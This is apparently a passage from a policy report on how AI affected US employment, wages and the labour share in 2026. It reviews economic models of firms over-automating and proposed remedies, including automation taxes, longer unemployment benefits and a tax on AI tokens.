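Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, though the measure of sensitivity comes from older rate changes that mainly affected industries producing goods. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference, so over-hiring by software companies cannot be the main cause. Allowing for education halves the gap, and allowing for all three factors makes it small enough to be due to chance. But statistics alone can't determine whether the larger or smaller figure is better, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, and allowing for education may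 therefore remove part of AI's own effect.

Other researchers are more sceptical. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and falling employment. Frank and colleagues found that exposed occupations were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. The payroll data partly support this scepticism. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came after November 2022, and the fall continued after interest rates had started to come down.

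The most serious doubt is about the size of the effect. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 per cent between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP data show a gap of 13.2 per cent for the same period. ADP's sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, although a study of government administrative records found a similar pattern by age and industry. AI has probably made it harder for young people to start an office career, but 19 per cent looks more like an upper estimate than a typical one for the country as a whole.

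### Jobs that employers never filled

Young workers' employment fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because they lost existing jobs more often. Since 2022, the rate at which they left or lost jobs has dropped at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and the non-profit RAISE US, describes the same pattern across white-collar jobs of all kinds. The United States had about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million (4.5 per cent) fewer than the 33.4 million that growth at the 2005–19 rate would have produced (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

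So less than half of the 1.5 million is a fall in the number of jobs since April 2023. The rest is growth that didn't happen, which the researchers estimate by assuming that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. They mention interest rates and earlier over-hiring as possible causes besides AI. Their figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average, while in the broader economy that share had hardly changed.

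An employer can cut a workforce quickly by not replacing people who leave. Suppose a bank has 1,000 service staff and 15 per cent leave each year. If it replaces none of them, it will have 850 staff after one year and about 720 after two. It will have removed about 280 jobs without dismissing anyone. If 50 people would have applied for each vacancy, nobody can say which of them would have been hired.

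Most help for displaced workers starts with a dismissal. A laid-off worker has an end date, a previous wage, usually a claim to unemployment benefit and perhaps a union that can challenge the decision, as Kathryn Sullivan's did. Someone the bank never hired has none of these, so officials could not identify them as displaced by AI. Governments can still offer training to everyone of a certain age, but that is education policy, and it only works if employers want to hire beginners afterwards.

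This is awkward for RAISE US, whose main purpose is to help people adapt. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for new kinds of education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Its founders do not treat the problem only as one of skills, since they also want to explore corporate tax changes that would encourage firms to keep people working. However, several of the companies helping to design the response also sell or buy the technology that may be causing the problem.

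### When employers say AI caused the layoffs

Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, announced in February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees, and its share price jumped. Dorsey said the business was strong and that AI tools let much smaller teams do the work.

Outsiders have good reason to doubt that AI was the whole explanation. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and about 13,000 four years later, so even after the cut it would have more staff than before the pandemic. Executives who hired too many people would rather credit new technology than admit the mistake to investors. But AI may well have made the cut possible or larger, and we can't tell from a single announcement how much it contributed. It would help to know whether Block later rehired people, and whether companies that had expanded as fast but used less AI made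 similar cuts. At the Commonwealth Bank, a union had been able to check a similar claim against the number of calls.

The people leaving Block need another job whether or not AI caused the cuts. The cause matters more for deciding what employers should pay for. Investors currently reward firms for blaming job cuts on AI, but if a government charged firms for displacing workers with AI, they would have a reason to blame something else.

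Surveys suggest that more employers expected AI to reduce their workforce than later reported that it had. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32 per cent of respondents to a 2025 McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, only 14 per cent said it had, and two thirds reported little or no change in employment because of AI. An employer who wrongly expects to need fewer people may still hire fewer, or offer existing staff smaller raises.

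### Pay where jobs survive

In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found large differences in young workers' employment by AI exposure, but little difference in their base pay. New hires' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. The power account predicts lower pay as well as fewer jobs, and the bargaining example suggests that pay should fall first, which is mostly the reverse of these results. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real pay did grow more slowly in exposed jobs, as the example would predict, but the difference was small and not specific to the young.

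Employers may find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut an advertised salary. AI can also take over the simplest parts of a job, leaving work that needs more expertise and pays better, and that higher pay would hide losses elsewhere. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of income in some of the occupations most exposed to AI.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite pattern. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The reduction was 10.7 per cent among the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners had no significant loss. Edlich and Slok put the total wage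 loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

If that held up, it would strongly support the power account. But low-paid workers had unusually large raises during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, so slower growth afterwards could partly be a return to normal. The study also compares whole occupations, where average pay can change because different people are doing the work. The payroll study follows the same people from year to year and finds much smaller differences. So far, the evidence for lower pay in exposed jobs is weaker than the evidence for less hiring.

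### Profits and who owns them

The power account fits the data better for the economy as a whole. Workers in American businesses outside farming received 52.8 per cent of output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That was the lowest share since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9 per cent in early 2000, as Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* notes. A different measure, which counts only employees' pay but covers the whole economy, fell to 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on course to be the only year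 since 1929 in which employees received less than half of national income.

Profits rose at the same time. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, puts after-tax corporate profits at 12.2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter, up from 10.7 per cent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 per cent in 2000. The increase since the end of 2024 is worth about $460 billion a year, or $3,300 per household.

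AI is only part of the reason profits have risen and the labour share has fallen. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303 per cent in computers and electronics, which includes chips, and by 270 per cent in the information industry. But they also rose by 292 per cent in chemicals, a category made up largely of drug companies, and by 590 per cent in fossil fuels. The labour share had also been falling for decades, and economists had already blamed earlier machines, dominant firms and weak unions. It fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 1987 and 2019, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a faster drop of 1.6 per cent, or almost a full percentage point, in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The share often moves quickly for a year or two, so this drop could still reverse.

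The companies building AI have so far spent much more on it than they have earned from it. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an article in the left-wing magazine *In These Times*, reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle were expected to invest over $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its filing implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on what knowledge workers worldwide earn. The article also cites an *Economist* calculation that AI would need about $3 trillion in revenue by 2030, nearly a fifth of what all American workers are paid, to give investors a normal return.

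Some of that revenue could come from customers paying for things that nobody produces today, rather than out of wages. But investors have bet that AI will do a large amount of work that people now do. The magazine thinks they are probably wrong, in which case the owners will lose heavily. Workers would not necessarily gain, since a collapse in investment could cause a recession.

If the investors are right, the gains will go to a fairly small group. According to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth, the richest tenth of American households have held close to nine tenths of all shares in recent years, and the poorer half about 1 per cent. Someone with an ordinary pension fund owns a little of Nvidia or Microsoft, but rarely enough to replace a salary.

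### Higher wages from a smaller share

The hourly wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so workers can earn more even as their share falls, as in the task model. If output per hour rises from 100 to 115 while the labour share falls from 60 to 55 per cent, the hourly wage rises from 60 to 63.25, or about 5 per cent. Owners' income per hour worked rises from 40 to 51.75, or about 29 per cent.

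Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this favourable case is the usual one. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling both labour and capital doubles output, the wage-maximising labour share depends only on capital per worker. If workers do tasks that the available machines could do better, automating those tasks lowers labour's share but raises output enough to raise the average wage. Using data for 1954–2019, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the American labour share raises wages by 2.4 per cent, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth over the period. They find that the share was above the wage-maximising level in all twelve rich countries they studied.

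The proof assumes that technology causes the fall in the share. Autor and Kausik say that if firms are instead using market power or taking rents from workers, a falling share would reduce wages directly, with no offsetting gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on well-paid jobs makes that possibility hard to dismiss. The average wage can also rise while many people's wages fall.

Recent figures look less favourable than the 1954–2019 estimate. Output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, while the labour share fell by 1.6 per cent. Together, these changes imply that the hourly wage rose by about 0.5 per cent, measured against the prices of what businesses produce. If the long-run estimate held over a single year, the falling share alone should have added nearly 4 per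 cent. Measured against the prices workers pay, hourly compensation fell by 3.1 per cent in the second quarter, even though productivity grew (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). One year is too short to overturn an estimate based on sixty-five, but workers have not yet received the raise predicted in the favourable case.

Even if wages rise, the argument about power remains. In the example above, each worker is about 5 per cent richer, but owners' income has risen from two thirds of workers' income to more than four fifths, and owners can spend the extra on lobbying, campaigns or more machines. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, gets a similar division from a very different model, in which AI raises wages but raises the return on AI capital most. Someone whose main concern is poverty could reasonably welcome this outcome. Autor and Kausik warn, however, that if workers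 own little of the capital, a low labour share could threaten democratic government, as mineral wealth has in some countries.

### What workers fear

Public opinion does not fully match either account. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a review of AI's political effects, reports that many people fear losing their own jobs to AI while a majority seem optimistic about its overall impact, though answers vary with age and question wording. Pew's 2017 survey found nearly the opposite, with Americans more worried about automation in general than about their own jobs. If the change is real, the worry has become more personal, perhaps because people now work with tools that might replace them.

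The same review finds that models give widely different predictions of which occupations are vulnerable, and suggests that this may be one reason opinion is so unsettled. A worker who wants to follow the standard advice and retrain for safer work cannot easily find out which work is safer.

### Predictions that need more time

Workers could still adapt later. The first affected group were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared, and the oldest of them are only just reaching 30. Researchers will need several more years of pay records to learn whether people who missed a first office job catch up by another route. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, and that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may need to move to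 other work. All of them would have some route into growing work, but only about one in seven could take it with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential such as a licence or certificate.

Governments publish wages and profits every quarter, but nobody publishes a measure of how much influence employees have over managers or ministers. The review of AI's political effects argues that the industry's enormous investments give it a stronger interest in shaping its own regulation. This is a reason to expect workers to lose influence, but it does not measure any loss. Contracts come closest to direct evidence. The East Coast dockworkers' contract suggests that workers who could already stop production still had leverage, but few people belong to a union in the white-collar jobs where hiring has slowed most.

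## 2026: models in which firms automate too much

Several economic models from 2026 show how automation could hurt owners as well as workers. Displaced workers are also customers, and if enough of them cut their spending, every firm sells less. But each firm still earns more by replacing its own staff, so firms keep automating past the point where they would all be better off stopping. In late 2026, though, American profits were at a record, and owners seemed to be gaining from changes that were putting some workers out of work.

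Firms in these models automate to cut costs, not to weaken workers or gain power over them. The harm arises because firms cannot bind one another to automate less. Rent dissipation is an exception, since a single employer would automate too much even if it had no rivals.

### How the trap works

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector with *N* identical firms. A person does a task for a wage *w*, and AI does it for a lower cost *c*. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate, starting with the easiest. Each further task costs more to integrate, and the friction *k* measures how fast that cost rises.

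Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. When a worker loses a job, new work or benefits replace a share η of the lost wage, and the sector loses sales equal to λ times the rest. The firm that automated the task keeps the whole saving but bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales.

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3. Workers spend half their wages in the sector, 30 per cent of lost income is replaced, the friction is 1 and there are five firms.

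| | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per automated task | *s* = *w* − *c* | 0.7 |
| Sales the sector loses per automated task | *ℓ* = λ(1 − η)*w* | 0.35 |
| Share of tasks that each firm automates | (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k* | 63% |
| Share that would maximise joint profit | (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k* | 35% |
| Tax per task that closes the gap | *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) | 0.28 |

Each automated task saves the firm 0.7 and reduces the sector's sales by 0.35, but only 0.07 of that 0.35 is the firm's own loss. The firm therefore keeps automating until the next task would cost 0.63 to integrate, which happens when AI does 63 per cent of the work. A single owner of all five firms would count the full 0.35 and stop at 35 per cent.

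For every hundred tasks, automating 35 would raise a firm's profit by 6.1 compared with automating none, while automating 63 raises it by only 2.2. Workers' income, including whatever replaces lost wages, falls from 100 to 75.5 in the first case and to 55.9 in the second.

Foresight does not help, because 63 per cent is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. This is a coordination failure in the everyday sense, since all five firms would gain if they all held back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas avoid the term because each firm would want to break an agreement to hold back, whereas economists usually use it for cases where firms only need to agree on a plan that each would then want to follow.

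### More competitors and better AI

More competition makes the excess worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the sales it destroys.

| Firms in the sector | Share of lost sales each firm bears | Tasks automated | Tax needed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 35% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 52.5% | 0.175 |
| 5 | 20% | 63% | 0.28 |
| 50 | 2% | 69% | 0.34 |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst problems in fragmented industries such as customer support, rather than among dominant technology firms. Employers with few rivals can hold down wages, so breaking up a dominant firm could help raise wages but make excessive automation worse.

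More productive AI widens the gap too. Each firm expects the extra output to win customers from its rivals, but they all expand together, so none gains market share. Falling wages do discourage automation. If the wage in the example dropped to 0.5, firms would automate only about 17 per cent of tasks, but the people still in work would earn half as much.

### What each policy changes

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies by whether each changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. A policy that fails this test can still help people a great deal.

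Retraining partly corrects excessive automation, because it raises the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. If they recovered 60 per cent instead of 30, firms would automate slightly more, 66 per cent of tasks, but the excess would shrink from 28 percentage points to 16. With full recovery there would be no excess, and if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be to subsidise automation.

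The example's 30 per cent looks pessimistic. The Pennsylvania workers of the 1980s had lasting losses of 27 to 42 per cent, depending on who is counted. With losses like those, the tax would be between 0.11 and 0.17.

A universal basic income fails the test because everyone receives it, displaced or not. It raises every firm's sales by the same amount however much the firm automates, so each firm's best choice is still to automate 63 per cent. But a payment to every worker of a fifth of the wage, funded from outside the sector, would raise workers' income in the example from 55.9 to 75.9. The automation tax would raise it to 75.5, before any of the revenue was spent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result is not a judgement on all basic income schemes, and that such payments could work alongside the tax.

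Forward Future's newsletter article *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs* objects that a basic income would change the automation rate. People with a guaranteed income could afford to retrain or wait for a better job, and would then recover more of their lost pay. That is plausible, but some people might work less instead, and the model cannot show which effect would be larger.

A tax on profits does not reduce automation, because the automation rate that gives a firm the highest profit before tax also gives it the highest profit after tax. The revenue could still pay for income support or retraining.

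Giving workers shares reduces automation slightly. If workers received half of all profits, firms would automate 61 per cent of tasks, and if they received all of them, 58 per cent. Workers would spend only half of this income in the sector, and that spending would be split among all five firms. No firm would volunteer to share its profits, because each 1 of profit it shared would bring back only 0.1 in sales. But in the model, workers receive dividends without votes. Workers who controlled their firm might automate less to keep their jobs, though the firm would then earn less than its rivals.

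Voluntary agreements break down because each firm can gain by cheating. If all five firms agreed to stop at 35 per cent and one secretly automated up to 63, its gain per hundred tasks would rise from 6.1 to 10, while each of the others' gains would fall to 4.2. Firms cannot easily see how much work their rivals have automated, and by the time they find out, the investment is hard to undo.

A union contract can bind a whole industry, as the East Coast dockworkers' does, and the union can enforce it, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas go too far when they say that collective bargaining faces the same obstacle. In the example, a contract that made all five firms pay 0.31 to each worker they replaced would also bring automation down to 35 per cent. But few industries have a union able to win such a contract.

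In their analysis, the automation tax is the only one of the six policies that fully closes the gap. It is a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm an action does to others so that whoever acts takes that harm into account. Each firm already bears 0.07 of the lost sales, and the tax charges it for the other 0.28.

Firms would still have reason to oppose the tax. At 35 per cent automation, a firm would pay 9.8 in tax per hundred tasks, which is more than the 6.1 it gains by automating. If the government refunded the revenue to firms in equal amounts, they would keep the full 6.1. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather the government spent it on displaced workers, who would spend only part of it on the firms' products. Their claim that owners and workers both gain from restraint is correct within the model, but owners gain from the tax only if they get most of the money back.

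### Where the money goes

The model first assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half their profits there, firms in the example would automate 58 per cent of tasks instead of 63. The gap narrows but does not close, because the money firms spend on integrating AI still leaves the sector.

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht responds to a scenario by Citrini Research in which AI layoffs cause an economic crisis. He objects that money that leaves one sector is income in another. Owners spend some of what they gain and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment, such as data centres.

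The worked example also assumes that workers spend half their wages in a single industry, which nobody does. If they spent 2 per cent there, the excess would be about one percentage point. Half is realistic if the "sector" is most of the economy, but then it also includes AI suppliers, builders and shareholders, whose spending counts too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the problem, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That is true, but the people who receive the money also spend it everywhere.

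In the basic model, firms produce as much as before, and the lost demand lowers prices rather than leaving goods unsold. Buyers get the same quantity for less, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure losses in money. They acknowledge, when they discuss more productive AI, that this measure understates what consumers gain.

Spending on AI has so far helped replace lost demand. Bivens writes that it supports the American economy through investment and through spending by households whose shares have risen in value. Both depend on investors' hopes, so they may not last.

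A heavy tax could also reduce investment, an effect that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a scenario in which automation greatly increases investment. In that scenario, a tax high enough to stop automation altogether would protect the pay of exposed workers but lower total consumption by 15 per cent and the capital stock by 39 per cent. A tax that only slowed automation would presumably do less damage.

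If the trap were already at work, profits should be falling in industries with mass layoffs. Profits across the economy have risen, although losses in a fragmented industry such as customer support might not show up in a national total. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has not reached the scale the trap requires, and describe their result as identifying a vulnerability rather than diagnosing the present economy.

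### Government action, new tasks and foreign rivals

Governments and central banks can also replace lost demand. Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026) starts from much the same problem, which it calls a "paradox of productivity", but includes a central bank. In its numerical example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 per cent and could raise output by 10 per cent.

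Fornaro and Wolf's formulas imply that if the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged, output ends about 7 per cent lower and workers' income nearly 12 per cent lower. If it keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by the full 10 per cent and workers' income by about 4.5 per cent, though workers lose at first. Fornaro and Wolf call their figures highly speculative, but the contrast shows how much the slump depends on monetary policy.

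The central bank might not manage this alone. Full employment at first requires lower real wages, and because employers rarely cut nominal pay, prices have to rise instead. Later, the interest rate needed to sustain demand could fall below zero, where central banks have little room to act. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. Such a subsidy would also work in the layoff trap. Paying firms 0.28 for every task that people still did would bring automation down to 35 per cent, as the tax would, but at public expense.

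Over time, new kinds of work would give displaced workers better jobs, so they would recover more of their income and the necessary tax would fall. The layoff model covers a single period, so it cannot show how long this would take.

Foreign competition is harder to deal with, because a taxed firm in the example would pay 0.58 for an automated task that a foreign rival gets for 0.3. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or charges at the border, as in carbon policy. Border charges would be harder to apply to automated accounting delivered over the internet than to steel.

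### A trap that firms could leave

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, describe a similar problem that is easier to fix. In their model, local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, either keep a team of specialists who work with AI or automate. Clients pay more for the team's work, but its wages are a fixed cost, so the team pays for itself only if sales are high.

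Suppose each team costs 40 and its members spend half of that on local services. Each firm sells 150 if every firm has a team, and 130 if none does. After paying for AI, a firm with a team keeps 70 per cent of its sales and an automated firm keeps 40 per cent.

| Profit | If this firm keeps a team | If this firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| All other firms keep teams | 65 | 60 |
| All other firms automate | 51 | 52 |

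Both situations are stable. Firms earn 65 when all of them have teams and 52 when none does, but in the second situation no firm gains by rebuilding its team alone. Economists call this a coordination failure. Firms may rebuild if they expect others to do so.

A temporary payment from automated firms to firms with teams would restore the better outcome. Banerjee and Wang compare it with rules in California and China that make carmakers buy credits from competitors that sell more electric cars. The payment needs no public money and ends once every firm has a team again. In the layoff trap, by contrast, the tax has to continue for as long as displaced workers lose income.

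Local ownership does not remove the problem under the model's assumption that fees for AI leave the region whoever owns the firms. That assumption fits Leeds better than San Francisco, which receives some of the fees. Avoiding excessive automation also depends on people adding enough value to what AI can do alone. If AI becomes capable enough on its own, automation becomes the only stable outcome.

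### Sharing the gains without slowing AI

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, July 2026) proposes taxing the workers who gain from AI and paying those who lose. Better AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the wages of workers who build AI and are also useful elsewhere, such as software architects.

Suppose the groups are the same size, each earns 50 when firms first adopt AI, and only the second group builds it. Jackson and Kanik's formulas then give these results:

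| Productivity of AI | Total output | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Tax on builders that restores the others to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 4 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 25% |
| 16 | 212.5 | 12.5 | 200 | 19% |

The tax rate rises and then falls because the builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the others' losses. Sharing the gains equally would require a rate that keeps rising, from 37.5 per cent in the second row to 47 per cent in the third.

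In the model, firms adopt AI just as fast with these taxes as without them, because people supply the same amount of labour whatever they earn and displaced workers all find other work at lower pay. The model also assumes no shortage of customers, so it leaves out the problem that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to correct with a tax. In practice, highly taxed engineers might move abroad.

In this version, the winners are workers because competition leaves AI companies with no profit. Jackson and Kanik also consider what would happen if a single company controlled AI. It would charge more, which would slow adoption and reduce the total gain. Early on, its profits would be too small to compensate the workers who lose, so the government would still have to tax the builders. Later, a tax on profits alone could be enough.

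### How large a tax

The example's tax of 0.28 would nearly double the price of an automated task. Earlier research on inequality supports a far smaller one. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, by Costinot and Werning, calculates the best robot tax for a government that also taxes income, using evidence on how robots had changed wages at different income levels. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes 2022) reports the result as 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. Werning said supporters of a steep robot tax were "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

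Costinot and Werning's figure is an estimate based on industrial robots from 1990 to 2007 and does not count lost customers. The 0.28 figure comes from illustrative numbers that nobody has measured for AI, so it can show how the tax would work but not how much a legislature should charge.

Economists also disagree about how a tax on robots should change over time. Costinot and Werning find that the optimal tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot has less effect on wages. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), Thuemmel finds governments should subsidise robots at first and tax them later, when they are cheaper and inequality is greater. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles favour a tax that falls to zero as displaced workers retire and younger workers choose other occupations.

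Any of these taxes would need a workable definition of automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the research, notes doubts about whether officials could define and administer such a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and audits. That could work for a bank that replaces 45 people with a voice bot, but would be much harder for a new firm that used AI from its first day and never had workers to replace.

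## 2026: proposals on training, income, taxes and ownership

Members of Congress proposed several taxes on AI in 2026, while economists still disagreed about how large such a tax should be. They had started over the winter of 2025–26 with smaller proposals to count layoffs and train workers. By the summer, some wanted to tax AI companies to pay for public jobs, and one proposed taking half of those companies' shares. None of the bills described here had become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse unless reintroduced.

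### Counting layoffs and training workers

Many of the year's bills would create training programmes for people who lose their jobs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The two parties have also found it easiest to work together on training. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from two Republican and two Democratic senators, would have federal officials track layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, improve their forecasts for each occupation and study a rapid retraining programme (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). A separate House bill would make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. Neither count would include people whom employers never hired, and employers would have some freedom to decide which layoffs to blame on AI.

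Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a tax credit for companies that train their staff in subjects such as machine learning and writing prompts. It would cover 30 per cent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee each year. The company would presumably choose the course. The study of AI-exposed workers by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that general training paid off better than training for AI-intensive jobs. However, the participants were looking for new work, whereas the credit would fund training for people who still have a job.

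Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a larger training scheme in July. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would create a temporary fund and raise money from AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". Taxpayers, by contrast, funded the retraining law of 1962. But the infrastructure charge would not depend on whether anyone had lost a job, so it would affect an employer's choice between a worker and a program only if it raised the price of AI.

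### Longer unemployment benefits

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 October to improve unemployment insurance. Three other Democrats co-sponsored it, including Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate. States run this insurance and set most of the rules, so people who lose the same job in different states can get very different help. The bill would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by January 2028 and to replace a minimum share of wages. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent.

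Wyden presented the bill as preparation for job losses from AI, but people would not have to prove that AI caused theirs. This would avoid disputes like the one over how much AI had to do with Block's layoffs.

The 8.5 per cent trigger is better suited to a sudden crisis than to a gradual loss of jobs. National unemployment has reached that level in only four periods since the Second World War: the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. The Burning Glass Institute estimated that the United States was missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs in 2026. Even if each of those jobs meant one more unemployed person, they would add only about 0.9 percentage points to the national rate.

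Better benefits also affect bargaining. In the earlier example, where AI could do a worker's job for 50, raising the worker's outside option from 40 to 48 raised the wage from 45 to 49. But the worker would then refuse any wage below 48, so the job would end once AI cost less than 48, rather than less than 40. Unemployment insurance also slightly discourages layoffs, because states generally charge employers a higher payroll tax after they lay people off. But an employer that shrinks by not replacing people who leave avoids that increase, and the federal government would pay the full cost of Wyden's extended benefits.

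The bill also contains an allowance for jobseekers. American researchers proposed a similar allowance in 2016 for people who do not qualify for unemployment insurance, including those looking for a first job. If Wyden's version covers the same people, it would help some of the young workers whom most other aid for displaced workers does not cover.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, had already warned in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) that if AI removed a great many jobs, workers would need other policies as well as benefits. In November the centre published a longer plan. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that not knowing how many jobs AI will remove is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That is a strong argument for better unemployment insurance, which would be useful in any recession,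 but a weaker one for measures that would be expensive to reverse if the job losses never came.

The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) paired the benefits with "fair contributions from data centers". Wyden had earlier proposed a new excise tax and changes to how the government taxes AI data centres, with some of the money going to displaced workers.

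### A tax on tokens to pay for jobs

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 6 August. The bill would tax AI directly through a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. It went to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. Casar argued in The American Prospect that such a tax is practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers.

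Under the bill, a large AI company would owe the higher of two amounts. While unemployment is 5 per cent or less, these are 2 per cent of the value of its tokens and 3 per cent of its revenue from AI. The revenue amount would normally be higher, unless the tokens were worth more than one and a half times what the company charged for them, as might happen if it gave AI away with other software. Both amounts are based on value, not the number of tokens, so a company could not cut its tax by packing more text into each token.

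The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. According to Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), it would make grants to states, cities, tribes, charities, unions and colleges, which would hire people to build housing, repair infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, adds that the jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week and health insurance, and that up to a fifth of the money could go to training. The agency shares its initials with Franklin Roosevelt's Works Progress Administration, which employed more than 3 million people at its peak in 1938.

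Casar's tax would probably not raise enough for a programme that large. If AI companies' annual revenue grew from its far lower current level to $3 trillion, which the *Economist* calculates would give their investors a normal return, a 3 per cent tax would raise $90 billion a year. That would fund 1.5 million jobs if each cost $60,000 in pay, benefits and administration. The bill would raise the rates as unemployment rose, so the same AI sales would then fund more jobs.

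Casar wants the tax to fund jobs and slow job losses, but its starting rates would do little to slow them. He says the tax would help cancel out the tax advantage that companies get from automating a job. American employers pay payroll taxes of 7.65 per cent on most wages, so a 3 per cent tax on AI would offset less than half of that. In the layoff-trap example, a 3 per cent tax on AI would reduce the share of tasks that firms automate from 63 to about 62 per cent, though the firms would earn most if they automated 35 per cent. However, the starting rates are close to the 1 to 3.7 per cent that Costinot and Werning estimated for industrial robots.

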